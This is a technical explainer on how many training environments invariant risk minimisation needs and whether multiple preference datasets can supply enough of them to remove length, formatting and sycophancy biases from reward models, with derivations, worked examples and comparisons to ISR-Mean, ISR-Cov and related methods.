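# How many training environments invariant learning needs, and whether preference datasets supply them

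## What does invariant learning need from its environments, and how does that apply to reward models?

Invariant learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model on data from several sources and steer it towards relations that hold in all of them. These methods are meant to prevent a common failure, in which a model scores well on its training data by using a misleading cue and then does badly on data where the cue no longer predicts the right answer. The best known is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019).

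Reward models can fail in the same way. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that should rise with the quality of the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to write responses that score highly. The reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the response that a person or another model preferred. If the longer response tends to win, the reward model can learn to reward length instead of quality. Each public dataset of such pairs, or preference source, has its own prompts, response generators and labellers, so preference sources are a natural choice for the multiple environments that invariant learning needs. Whether this can work depends on how many sources there are and how much they differ.

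### Preference pairs and how length gets in

The standard reward model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, rests on the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise comparison. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, the model sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A reward gap of 0 between two responses means each is equally likely to be preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-reward response has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the average of −log σ(m) over all pairs, where the margin m is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other. Because the loss depends only on differences in reward, adding an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change it. This is one reason comparisons underdetermine the reward.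 Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that when the reward is underdetermined, a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out when a spurious feature gets weight. They studied direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, but in their linear setting the problem is the same logistic regression on difference features (the features of one response minus those of the other). Take just two of these, a quality difference q and a length difference ℓ, each measured as winner minus loser, with weights a and b. For small margins, and up to a constant scale, their condition for the optimum becomes

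mean(q²)·a + mean(qℓ)·b = 2·mean(q)
mean(qℓ)·a + mean(ℓ²)·b = 2·mean(ℓ).

Solving for the length weight gives

b = 2·[mean(q²)·mean(ℓ) − mean(qℓ)·mean(q)] / [mean(q²)·mean(ℓ²) − mean(qℓ)²].

Length can enter the learned reward because winners are longer on average (mean(ℓ) > 0). Even if winners and losers are equally long on average, it can enter through its correlation with quality, mean(qℓ). Both averages are properties of the distribution, so adding more pairs from it does not change b.

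Moya and colleagues state that b is "generically" nonzero. The exception is when winning answers tend to be longer by exactly the amount that length's correlation with quality predicts, which makes the numerator zero. This happens when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model on quality alone and the features capture quality completely (author's derivation). A correlation between length and quality is therefore not enough to give length weight. Length gets weight if labellers prefer the longer of two equally good answers, or if the features miss some part of quality that length helps predict, and both seem likely in practice.

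Experiments support this. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT, in which people compared long answers to questions; Stack, which ranks technical answers by upvotes; and RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues. Reward correlated with response length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, although the longer response won only slightly more often in the datasets. The researchers then trained a language model with a reward based only on length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred it to the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with the learned reward. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that a reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, rewards wordiness, while state-of-the-art reward models can overcorrect and penalise it.

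When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward in RLHF, responses became shorter as intended, but the language model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, because optimisation shifted to another cue. Invariant learning would be useful here because it is meant to discard unstable cues without needing a list of them.

### Environments and the invariance penalty

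An environment is a body of data on one prediction problem, gathered under its own conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of photographs of cows, 80% of which show green pasture in one country and 90% in another. Pooled training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), merges the two collections and minimises the average loss. The resulting classifier relies on the grass because grass predicts "cow" in both collections. Merging discards the difference between 80% and 90%, which is the only sign in the data that grass is the less reliable cue.

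Traditional invariant methods require someone to divide the data into environments first, which *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) describes as a significant drawback. Preference data from several sources is already divided by source. But a division helps only if the parts follow different distributions. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so they count as a single environment.

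A regression problem from the IRM paper makes the idea exact. Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance v, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1, so X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. The best predictor from X₁ alone has weight 1 whatever v is. The best predictor from both puts weight v/(v + 1) on X₂, which is 0.91 in an environment with v = 10 and 0.95 in one with v = 20. X₂ improves the prediction in both environments, and only comparing them shows that its weight changes.

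IRM turns the comparison into a two-level optimisation problem. Let Φ be a representation, a function that turns the input into features, let w be a classifier on top of it, and let R_e be the average loss in environment e. The task is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w being a minimiser of R_e(·∘Φ) in every environment e.

The lower level requires the same classifier on these features to be optimal in every environment. A representation that includes X₂ fails this requirement because the optimal weights differ between the two environments.

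This problem is hard to solve, since every constraint contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore simplified it in steps. Any classifier can be absorbed into the representation, so they fixed w at the number 1 and let Φ be the whole predictor. For a convex loss, w = 1 is optimal in an environment exactly when the derivative of the loss with respect to w is zero there. They squared that derivative and added it to the loss with a weight λ:

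minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ·(dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

This is IRMv1, the version in general use, and the squared derivative is the invariance penalty. Setting λ = 0 gives pooled training, and as λ grows, the predictor has to satisfy the condition more closely in each environment. The results on how many environments the method requires come from the fact that the penalty tests only one number per environment, however many features the predictor uses.

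### The penalty for a reward model

Now let each preference source be an environment and put the Bradley–Terry loss in place of R_e. Multiplying the reward by w multiplies every margin by w, and the derivative of −log σ(w·m) at w = 1 is −m·σ(−m). The IRMv1 objective for a reward model is therefore (author's derivation)

minimise Σ_e [ mean_e(−log σ(m)) + λ·(mean_e(m·σ(−m)))² ] over r,

where mean_e is the average over pairs in source e.

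When the reward model gives a pair a margin of size s in either direction, its predicted error rate is σ(−s). If its actual error rate on such pairs in a source is u, they contribute on average s·(σ(−s) − u) to the quantity in the bracket (author's derivation). The invariance penalty for a source is thus the square of the average gap between predicted and actual error, with each pair weighted by its margin size s. It is large when the reward model is overconfident or underconfident on that source as a whole. A cue that predicts preferences equally well in every source leaves no such gap, whether the cue is quality or length.

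Two cases show the limits of this. In the first, a reward model gives every response the same score. Its penalty is zero, so only its loss of log 2 (0.693) per pair counts against it, and very large values of λ can therefore push a model towards constant scores. In the second, the sources have identical distributions. At the pooled optimum, no rescaling of the reward lowers the total loss, so the derivatives sum to zero across sources. Identical sources also have equal derivatives, so each derivative is zero. The pooled solution then minimises both the loss and the penalty, and IRMv1 returns it for any λ (author's derivation).

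### Why theory about two-class data carries over

The main theorems on IRM concern binary classification. Preference data consist of pairs of responses, but they are easy to put in that form. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat reward modelling as binary classification, where the input is an ordered pair of responses and the label is +1 if the first wins and −1 if the second does. They prove that swapping the responses in each pair with probability 1/2, which also flips the label, balances the two classes and leaves the loss of any reward model unchanged.

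Suppose the two responses in each pair appear in random order, and define the difference features as the first response's features minus the second's. Let μ_e be the mean of the winner's features minus the loser's in source e. The difference features have mean +μ_e when the first response wins and −μ_e when it loses, with the same spread around the mean in both cases.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed this model in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They draw a label of +1 or −1, then Gaussian features whose mean is the label times a fixed vector. The vector and the variance are the same in every environment for the invariant features, but may change for the others. The best predictor from the invariant features is linear, with weights 2μ_c/σ_c², where μ_c is the fixed vector for those features and σ_c² is their variance. Its intercept depends only on how common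 each class is. The intercept is zero when the classes are equally common, as a reward model requires because it has no intercept. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose opposite means for the two classes only to simplify the algebra, but preference pairs in random order have opposite means by construction.

For linear rewards, the correspondence is exact if the difference features are Gaussian. A nonlinear reward model can only represent classifiers of the form r(y₁) − r(y₂), so a theorem that a badly behaved nonlinear classifier exists applies to reward models only if that classifier has this form.

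The model also assumes that, once the winner is known, the length gap carries no further information about the quality gap. More seriously, it assumes that μ_c and σ_c² are the same in every environment, which for preference data means that the quality gap within pairs has the same distribution in all sources. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption in a Gaussian model without two classes.

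Real sources probably violate the assumption that quality gaps are similar across sources. RLCD produced losing responses by, for instance, instructing a model to be unhelpful, while Stack pairs two answers that people wrote as real attempts to help. Singhal and colleagues' reward models predicted the label correctly for 61.5% of held-out pairs on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Those accuracies aren't conclusive, because they reflect length as well as quality, but they would be surprising if the quality gaps were alike.

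How much this matters depends on the kind of violation. Suppose the quality gap has mean 1 and variance 4 in one source, so that its correct weight is 0.5. If another source has mean 0.5 and the same variance, the correct weight there is 0.25, and quality itself looks like an unstable cue that the penalty should suppress. If the variance in the second source is 2 instead, the weight is 0.5 in both and quality looks stable (author's calculation). IRM itself requires only that a given quality gap lead to the same chance of winning in every source, so sources can differ in how wide their gaps are but not in how careful their labellers are. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) names unequal reliability of the reward across contexts as a difficulty that sets preference-based training apart from earlier uses of IRM.

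### Colored MNIST, the standard success

The best-known IRM experiment meets these conditions by design. Arjovsky and colleagues took MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and labelled each image 0 if it showed a digit from 0 to 4 and 1 if it showed a digit from 5 to 9. They then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green according to its resulting label, but flipped the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment and 0.1 in the other. Colour therefore agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time, respectively, which makes it a better cue than shape in both environments. In the test environment they flipped the colour with probability 0.9, so a model that relies on colour is usually wrong.

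These are the accuracies they reported in 2019, averaged over ten runs for the trained models:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

Pooled training relied on colour, and its test accuracy fell far below chance. IRM had lower training accuracy, but its test accuracy came within about six points of a model trained without colour. The only information identifying colour as the spurious cue was that it agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.

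That difference yields a rather small penalty. A classifier that uses colour alone, calibrated to the pooled data, predicts an error rate of 15% in both environments, where the actual rates are 20% and 10%. Its penalty is 0.0075 per environment and its loss is 0.42, against a loss of 0.56 for the best classifier that uses shape alone. λ therefore has to exceed about 19 for the shape classifier to score better on the objective (author's calculation). This is not a problem with ample data and a free choice of λ, but it would be if the two error rates were closer, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the difference between them.

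Colored MNIST has two environments and one spurious cue, and its designers chose how much the environments differ. A developer with three or four preference sources can't control how much they differ, and faces several cues, including length, formatting, tone and agreement with the user. The sources may well be biased in the same direction on all of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that linear IRM is guaranteed to find the invariant predictor only when there are more environments than spurious directions, and they expect complex data to typically have more spurious directions than environments. Zhou and colleagues argue that diversity among environments matters more than their number. It is therefore unclear whether three or four sources with similar length and style biases differ enough for the IRM penalty to produce a different reward model from pooled training.

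## How many environments does the linear theory require?

For linear predictors, the number of environments IRM needs grows with the number of features or, according to a sharper analysis, with the number of spurious directions among them. A spurious direction is one independent way misleading cues can vary. Length and list formatting count as two if they can differ separately between two responses. The theorems below assume unlimited data in every environment, so they describe environment complexity, the number of environments a method needs when there is no sampling error.

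### A count based on features

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a result for regression, assuming that the label follows the same linear rule in every environment, Y = g·Z₁ + ε. Here Z₁ is a set of hidden variables, g is a fixed set of weights, and ε is noise with mean zero, independent of Z₁. Other hidden variables, Z₂, may be related to Z₁ and to the noise in any way, and the relation may change between environments. The data contain X, a list of d features that mix Z₁ and Z₂ linearly. They also assume that some linear map recovers Z₁ from X.

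The representation Φ and the classifier w are both linear here, and the rank of Φ, written r, is the number of independent features it keeps. Suppose that w is optimal for Φ in every training environment. The theorem states that the resulting predictor is the invariant one, which relies on Z₁ alone, provided that the training environments lie in "linear general position" and number more than

d − r + d/r.

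With nine features and a representation that keeps three, the formula gives 9, so ten environments are enough. If the representation keeps only one, the formula gives 17, so eighteen environments are needed.

Intuitively, each environment removes one degree of freedom. A linear predictor has d weights, which form a vector v. The invariance penalty is zero in environment e exactly when v·∇R_e(v) = 0, where ∇R_e(v) is the gradient of the loss. This means that scaling v slightly does not reduce the loss. The condition is one equation in d unknowns, and for squared loss its solutions form an ellipsoid through the origin, a surface with d − 1 dimensions. A second environment adds a second ellipsoid, and the intersection typically has d − 2 dimensions. With enough environments, only the invariant predictor and a few trivial solutions should remain.

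The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a predictor other than the invariant one is optimal for its representation Φ in every training environment. Then Φ sends the gradient in each environment to zero. If Φ has rank r, it sends only a space of d − r dimensions to zero, so all the gradients must lie in that space. But general position is the assumption that, for every predictor other than the invariant one, the gradients from the training environments span more than d − r dimensions, so no such predictor exists.

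The gradients can span more than d − r dimensions only if there are more than d − r environments. The extra d/r is there because the assumption covers every wrong predictor at once. Wrong predictors form a d-dimensional family, and for some of them the gradients may span too few dimensions by chance. Arjovsky and colleagues show, by counting dimensions, that with more than d − r + d/r environments this has probability zero if the covariances of the features vary freely between environments. In real data, the covariances may not vary freely.

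Rosenfeld and colleagues raise two objections to this theorem. First, the IRM objective doesn't control r, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the solution that training finds. Second, because d counts all observed features, the number of environments required becomes extreme for high-dimensional data. A reward model that scores responses from 4,096 features and keeps ten of them would need 4,496 environments (author's calculation).

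### Why two environments can be enough

Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic and say that two environments were often sufficient in their experiments, including Colored MNIST. In another experiment, they used three environments to predict Y from ten causes and ten effects, with one environment also used to choose λ. They ran eight variants, some with hidden confounders and some with scrambled features. With d = 20 and r = 10, the theorem requires more than twelve environments, but IRM recovered the weights more accurately than pooled training or an earlier causal method in all eight variants.

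Their small regression problem with the cause X₁ and the effect X₂ shows how this can happen. X₁ has the same variance v as the noise in Y. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the penalty is zero when

v·(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

If this holds for two different values of v, the bracket and b² must both be zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1 (author's calculation). Two environments leave only the invariant predictor and the constant predictor, whereas the theorem requires more than three environments. If Y had ten effects, each with its own noise of variance 1, the last term would be the sum of ten squared weights, and two environments would still remove all ten effects.

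This is possible because the environments differ only in the noise level v, while the noise in the effects stays fixed. Such a difference is unusually helpful, and Arjovsky and colleagues left the question of which problems have it to future work. In *Against All Likelihood*, David Lopez-Paz (2026), one of those colleagues, describes IRM as "doubly underspecified" because training covers only some of the possible environments and only finitely many examples from each. He also acknowledges that the evidence for IRM's superiority over pooled training was limited. He quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who wrote that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments.

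### A count based on spurious directions

Rosenfeld and colleagues found a sharp threshold for the number of environments, E, that depends on the number of spurious directions, d_s, rather than the number of features. Their theorem covers the Gaussian two-class model that fits preference pairs in random order.

- If E > d_s, then under conditions they call mild, every linear representation with a non-zero classifier that is optimal in all training environments uses invariant features only.
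- If E ≤ d_s and the environments' spurious means are linearly independent, some linear representation that includes spurious features also has a classifier that is optimal in all of them. Its loss and its error rate are both lower than those of the best invariant predictor.

When E ≤ d_s, IRM will return the spurious solution even with perfect optimisation and unlimited data, because that solution satisfies the constraint and predicts better than the invariant one.

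The argument is easiest to follow for a linear reward model when the spurious features have the same variance σ² in every source (author's simplification of their proof). Let the margin on a pair be a·(invariant differences) + b·(spurious differences), each taken as winner minus loser. In source e the margin is Gaussian with

mean M_e = a·μ_c + b·μ_e and variance V = |a|²σ_c² + |b|²σ²,

where μ_c and μ_e are the means of the invariant and spurious difference features. The best factor by which to rescale this margin is 2M_e/V. The penalty is zero in every source when that factor is 1 in every source. V is the same everywhere, so M_e has to be the same everywhere too. The invariant part a·μ_c already is. What remains is the requirement

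b·μ_e = k for every source e, with the same number k each time.

Each source gives one linear equation, whose unknowns are k and the d_s weights in b. If there are d_s + 1 independent equations, the only solution is b = 0, and the reward model uses no spurious features. With d_s sources or fewer, there is a solution with b ≠ 0. This solution is a weighted sum of biases that is equally strong in every source, and the penalty tests only for equal strength.

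Rosenfeld and colleagues construct this bad solution, allowing the variance σ_e² to differ between sources. They choose a unit vector u such that u·μ_e = s·σ_e² in every source, with s as large as possible. Such a vector exists because the means are linearly independent. The combined feature along u then has mean s·σ_e² and variance σ_e², so its optimal weight is 2·s·σ_e²/σ_e² = 2s in every source. Adding this feature to the invariant ones gives a classifier strictly more information about the label, and therefore a lower loss.

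When E is smaller than d_s, there are also d_s − E directions along which the mean is zero in every training source. The representation can include these too, for a total of d_s + 1 − E spurious directions. The classifier in the construction gives them no weight, so all the harm comes from u.

To test the threshold, Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated data with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% on data like the training data. At test time they reversed the sign of every spurious mean. Over five runs, IRM behaved like pooled training with up to six environments and performed far better under the reversal with more than six. With exactly six, it occasionally found the invariant solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest this is because the bad solution is then a single point, which an optimiser can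 easily miss. The older formula requires ten environments here (author's calculation).

Training often collapsed to the pooled solution without careful tuning of λ and the learning rate. The threshold is therefore the minimum number of environments needed for success under good conditions, when the environments are known and the model matches the theory.

### Three sources and three biases

An example with preference data shows how the failure looks in practice (all numbers in it are the author's own). Suppose there are three preference sources and three spurious features: length, use of lists and warmth of tone. Every difference feature has variance 1 given the winner. The preferred response tends to be longer, to contain more lists and to be warmer in all three sources, but by different amounts:

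| Source | Length | Lists | Tone | ⅔·length + ⅔·lists + ⅓·tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The sum in the last column has a mean of exactly 1 in every source, and its variance is also 1 in every source because (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) has length 1. Its optimal weight is therefore 2 in all three sources, and the invariance penalty is zero. Each individual bias has a mean that varies across the sources, so a developer who inspected the biases one at a time might wrongly expect the penalty to suppress them.

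Add one invariant feature, quality, with mean 0.8 and variance 1. Among linear reward models with zero penalty, the one with the lowest loss is

1.6·quality + 1.33·length + 1.33·lists + 0.67·tone.

The next table gives the share of pairs that different reward models would order correctly, both in the training sources and in a setting where the three biases have changed sign. The weights for pooled training are proportional to the average means, and logistic regression would find almost the same weights here.

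| Reward model | Training sources | Biases reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 79% | 79% |
| Combined bias only | 84% | 16% |
| Quality and combined bias (the IRM solution) | 90% | 39% |
| Pooled training | about 91% | about 36% |

IRM loses less than one percentage point of training accuracy and gains about three under reversal. It would need to gain over forty to match the reward model that uses quality alone. Increasing λ makes no difference, because the penalty on the IRM solution is already zero.

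So much bias survives for a geometrical reason. Each source's three means define a point in space, and the three points lie on the plane 2·length + 2·lists + tone = 3. With unit variances, the strength of the surviving combination equals the distance from the origin to that plane, which is 1.0. The points are 1.10, 1.02 and 1.06 from the origin, so comparing three sources has removed only about 6% of the average bias. Similar sources form a tight cluster away from the origin, and a plane through a tight cluster often passes far from the origin too. It passes close to the origin only if some sources have much weaker biases overall than others.

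The second row of the table illustrates another theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues. With E ≤ d_s and linearly independent means, there is a predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint using spurious features *alone*, and it has a lower error rate than the best invariant predictor in every source where

s·σ_e > |μ_c|/σ_c.

Each side is a mean divided by a standard deviation, so the condition compares the strength of the combined bias with the strength of the invariant features. In the example, the condition is 1.0 > 0.8. The theorem's other condition concerns the classifier's intercept and always holds for reward models.

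The main theorem leaves open the possibility that the spurious features contribute very little, but the second theorem rules this out when the biases are strong. To check how often the second theorem's condition would hold, Rosenfeld and colleagues drew environments at random around a shared bias. At unit variance, the strength of the best spurious combination was close to √(d_s − E). A predictor based only on spurious features kept its advantage until E reached roughly d_s minus the number of invariant features. Each new environment thus weakens the combination a little, and most of the benefit comes only as E approaches d_s.

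### What a fourth source has to add

If the developer adds a fourth source, D, with means (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) and the same variances, the combined bias has a mean of 0.7 there. Its optimal weight in D is therefore 1.4 instead of 2, and the penalty on the earlier solution is no longer zero. No other combination of the biases can replace it, because the first three sources require b = k(⅔, ⅔, ⅓) and source D requires 0.7k = k, which is true only for k = 0. With a large enough λ, the best reward model therefore uses quality alone (author's calculation).

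A fourth source with means (0.7, 0.7, 0.2) would not help, even though it has a weaker length bias and a stronger list bias than any of the others. Its combined bias is again 0.467 + 0.467 + 0.067 = 1.0, so it lies on the same plane. Its means equal 1.5 times those of source B minus 0.5 times those of source A.

Rosenfeld and colleagues exclude such cases with a non-degeneracy condition. If a source's means can be written as a weighted sum of other sources' means, the weights must not add up to 1. For four sources and three biases, this means that the four points must not share a plane. They correctly note that the condition fails with probability zero if the means come from any continuous distribution, but this is little help in practice. Four points *near* a common plane satisfy the condition and still produce only a tiny penalty. With finite data and a limited λ, that penalty may be too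 small to change which reward model is learned.

Their other non-degeneracy condition concerns variances. For each source it takes the weighted sum used above and forms the ratio

(σ_e² − weighted sum of the other variances) / (1 − sum of the weights),

and it requires this ratio to differ between at least two sources. When all variances are equal, the ratio is the same for every source, so the condition fails. The conclusion survives anyway, by the argument with b·μ_e = k.

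With unequal variances, the condition can't hold at E = d_s + 1, because an affine function of the means can fit d_s + 1 variances exactly, which makes the ratio the same for every source. The theorem's conclusion can then fail too (author's derivation). For example, suppose length is the only bias and there are two sources. Length has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first source, and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. Quality has mean 1 and variance 1 in both. The reward 2.41·quality + 1·length has a margin with mean 3.41 and variance 6.83 in the first source, and mean 4.41 and variance 8.83 in the second. The optimal rescaling factor is 2 × 3.41/6.83 = 1 in the first source and 2 × 4.41/8.83 = 1 in the second, so the penalty is zero. This reward model orders 90% and 93% of pairs correctly in the two sources, compared with 84% for quality alone, so IRM selects it even though there are more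 sources than biases.

The reason is that unequal variances add an unknown. The requirement for zero penalty becomes |b|²σ_e² − 2b·μ_e = k, where the coefficient of |b|² now differs between sources. Counting |b|² as a separate unknown brings the total to d_s + 2, and d_s + 2 sources with independent equations force b = 0. The exception needs quite unequal variances. If the second source's variance were 1.1, no such solution would exist for a quality feature of ordinary strength. But preference sources whose responses range from single sentences to long essays could easily differ threefold in the variance of length, so the safe count for them is d_s + 2.

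### How many spurious directions a reward model faces

Whether there are enough sources depends on d_s, the number of spurious directions. Three sources suffice for at most two spurious directions, and four for at most three. If the variances differ a lot, each limit drops by one. In slides for a talk, Rosenfeld and colleagues judged that E > d_s "seems unachievable in practice", but they were considering high-dimensional data such as images. Preference data might be simpler, since a few crude cues could account for most of the bias.

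Studies that measure biases one by one usually list about five. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They rewrote responses to strengthen one of these at a time, keeping the rest as constant as they could, and compared the preferences of four reward models with those of people. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five style biases, including length in characters and the number of paragraph breaks. *One Bias After Another* reports problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five strong reward models, as well as biases related to answer order and towards the style of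 particular language models.

Searches that don't start from a fixed list find more cues. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derives six candidate mechanisms, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and quantified uncertainty, from only 50 response pairs scored by one reward model. *UNMASK* (2026) applies an automated search to RewardBench2, a six-part benchmark of human preferences, and finds that the cues differ between parts. Length and formatting mark the rejected responses in one part, while an apologetic refusal is the strongest cue in the safety part. None of 95 candidate features was significant in the part on following precise instructions, but there may be a cue that the method can't express.

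After removing overlaps, these lists contain at least eight directions: length, list formatting, paragraph breaks, jargon or prestigious wording, agreement with the user, vagueness, expressed confidence and the style of particular models (author's count). Removing eight directions would take nine sources with equal variances, or ten without. The count may be too high, because readers may find lists helpful, as the small disagreement over structure suggests, and a developer who treats structure as part of quality has one fewer direction to remove. It may also be too low, because the searches keep turning up cues that nobody had listed.

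Counting only what the labels reward gives a lower estimate. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* describes a method that breaks responses into simple concepts and selects those that predict the label. Across six preference datasets, five to ten concepts carried much of the predictive signal. *What's In My Human Feedback?* likewise reports a small number of interpretable features across seven datasets. Some of these concepts presumably reflect real quality, so a single dataset could have as few as three or four strong spurious ones. But d_s has to cover every spurious direction that matters in *any* of the sources, and sources with different prompts and labellers probably add their own cues.

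Biases also differ in strength, which the theorem doesn't account for. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training pairs from Skywork, a collection that combines several preference datasets. When only one response in a pair was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model that keeps a weak bias does less damage than one that keeps a strong bias, so a developer might accept failing the theorem's test on the weak ones. But the penalty removes whatever differs between sources, not the strongest biases first, and in the three-source example the strongest bias, length, kept a large weight.

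A small number of sources works best when the biases rise and fall together. Suppose source F has half of every bias in source A, with the same variances. Then b·μ_A = k and b·μ_A/2 = k, so k = 0. Two sources would be enough to make every spurious combination useless, however many biases there were (author's derivation). This is the preference-data counterpart of the helpful noise level in Arjovsky and colleagues' regression. It would arise if, for example, one group of labellers were twice as careful as another about looking past presentation, though greater care would probably also change the weight on quality.

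In the worst case, all sources have the same biases, and b·μ_e = k has non-zero solutions for any number of sources. Between these extremes, the number of sources E matters less than whether some weighted sum of the biases is about equally strong in every source. Some methods need fewer environments because they replace the IRM penalty with a test that yields more than one equation per environment.

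## Can other methods manage with fewer environments?

IRM needs more environments than there are spurious directions because its penalty yields only one equation per environment. But with d features, each environment supplies d averages and d(d + 1)/2 variances and covariances, and several methods compare these statistics directly. Others compress the model's output or fit a model of how the data arose. The table gives each method's environment complexity, a term from *Iterative Feature Matching* by Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021).

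| Method | Environments | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| ISR-Mean | d_s + 1 | Invariant features have the same average everywhere, given the label |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | Invariant features have the same covariance everywhere, and the variance of the spurious ones changes |
| Iterative feature matching | of order log d_s | As for ISR-Cov, with spurious covariances that vary at random |
| ISR-Multiclass | d_s/k rounded up, plus 1 | As for ISR-Mean, with k classes whose averages are unrelated |
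| Information bottleneck | no minimum | Invariant features hold all the information about the label |
| Latent-variable model (iCaRL) | t + 1 combinations of label and environment | t numbers describe the distribution of the hidden variables, and all of them vary |

### Comparing averages

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, proposed ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov for the Gaussian two-class model. Both find the directions free of spurious features first and train afterwards. For preference pairs, ISR-Mean takes these steps:

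1. In each source, average the winner's features minus the loser's.
2. Subtract the overall mean of these averages, and find the directions along which they still vary (by principal component analysis).
3. Remove those directions from the features.
4. Fit a linear reward to what remains, by pooled training.

Each source's average is the sum of an invariant part, which is the same in every source, and a spurious part. Step 2 cancels the invariant part, so the remaining variation is spurious. The averages of E sources vary along at most E − 1 directions, so removing d_s biases requires d_s + 1 sources.

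ISR-Mean needs no fewer environments than IRM, but it has no λ to tune and no difficult optimisation. Its result also doesn't depend on variances. In the earlier example, where the variance of length was 1 in one source and 3 in the other, IRM kept length. The averages of the two sources differ only in length, so ISR-Mean removes length and returns only quality (author's calculation).

With too few sources, ISR-Mean fails in the same way as IRM. Sources A, B and C have three biases, but their averages vary along only two directions. Removing both directions leaves quality and the combination ⅔·length + ⅔·lists + ⅓·tone, and pooled training on these two features gives the same reward model that IRM selects (author's calculation). The data don't reveal this failure, because the averages of three sources vary along at most two directions whether there are two biases or twenty.

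Huh and Baidya's *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* builds a similar comparison into training. Their method, MRI-v1, requires the average of output times label to be equal in all environments. For a preference pair, output times label is the margin, so winners must lead losers by the same average margin in every source (author's derivation). For a linear reward, this constraint is linear in the weights, which leaves a single optimum. In a small regression problem with one spurious feature and two environments, the IRMv1 constraints allowed several isolated solutions, one with a lower training loss than the invariant predictor. Their proof doesn't assume Gaussian features, but it still needs more than d_s environments.

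### Comparing covariances

ISR-Cov needs only two sources. It computes the covariance matrix of the winner-minus-loser features in each and subtracts one matrix from the other, which cancels the invariant features. It then keeps the directions in which the difference is zero (the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues) and fits a linear reward to them. One subtraction can identify any number of biases, provided that the variance along every spurious direction differs between the two sources. Wang and colleagues ensure this by assuming that all spurious features in an environment share one variance, so that if one changes, all do. In sources A, B and C every variance is 1, so ISR-Cov could not distinguish the spurious features from the invariant ones.

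The two methods behaved as the theory predicts on synthetic data with five invariant and five spurious features, 10,000 examples per environment and between two and ten environments. ISR-Mean matched a model trained without usable spurious features once there were more than five environments. ISR-Cov matched that model with only two environments wherever the variances differed between environments. The variances already differed in one of the original benchmarks. In another, closer to the Gaussian two-class model, the variances were equal until Wang and colleagues altered the benchmark. Wang and colleagues warn that sampling noise can hide the zero eigenvalues when the variances are close, and they offer a more robust version that combines the results from several pairs of environments.

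Chen and colleagues also mention an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, and call it "extremely brittle". Their main method, iterative feature matching, makes a weaker comparison that carries over more easily to other models:

1. Divide the environments into separate groups.
2. With the first group, find the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances, given the label, are equal in all its environments. Discard the rest.
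3. Repeat on the surviving combinations with the next group, until only as many remain as there are invariant features.
4. Fit a classifier to these by pooled training.

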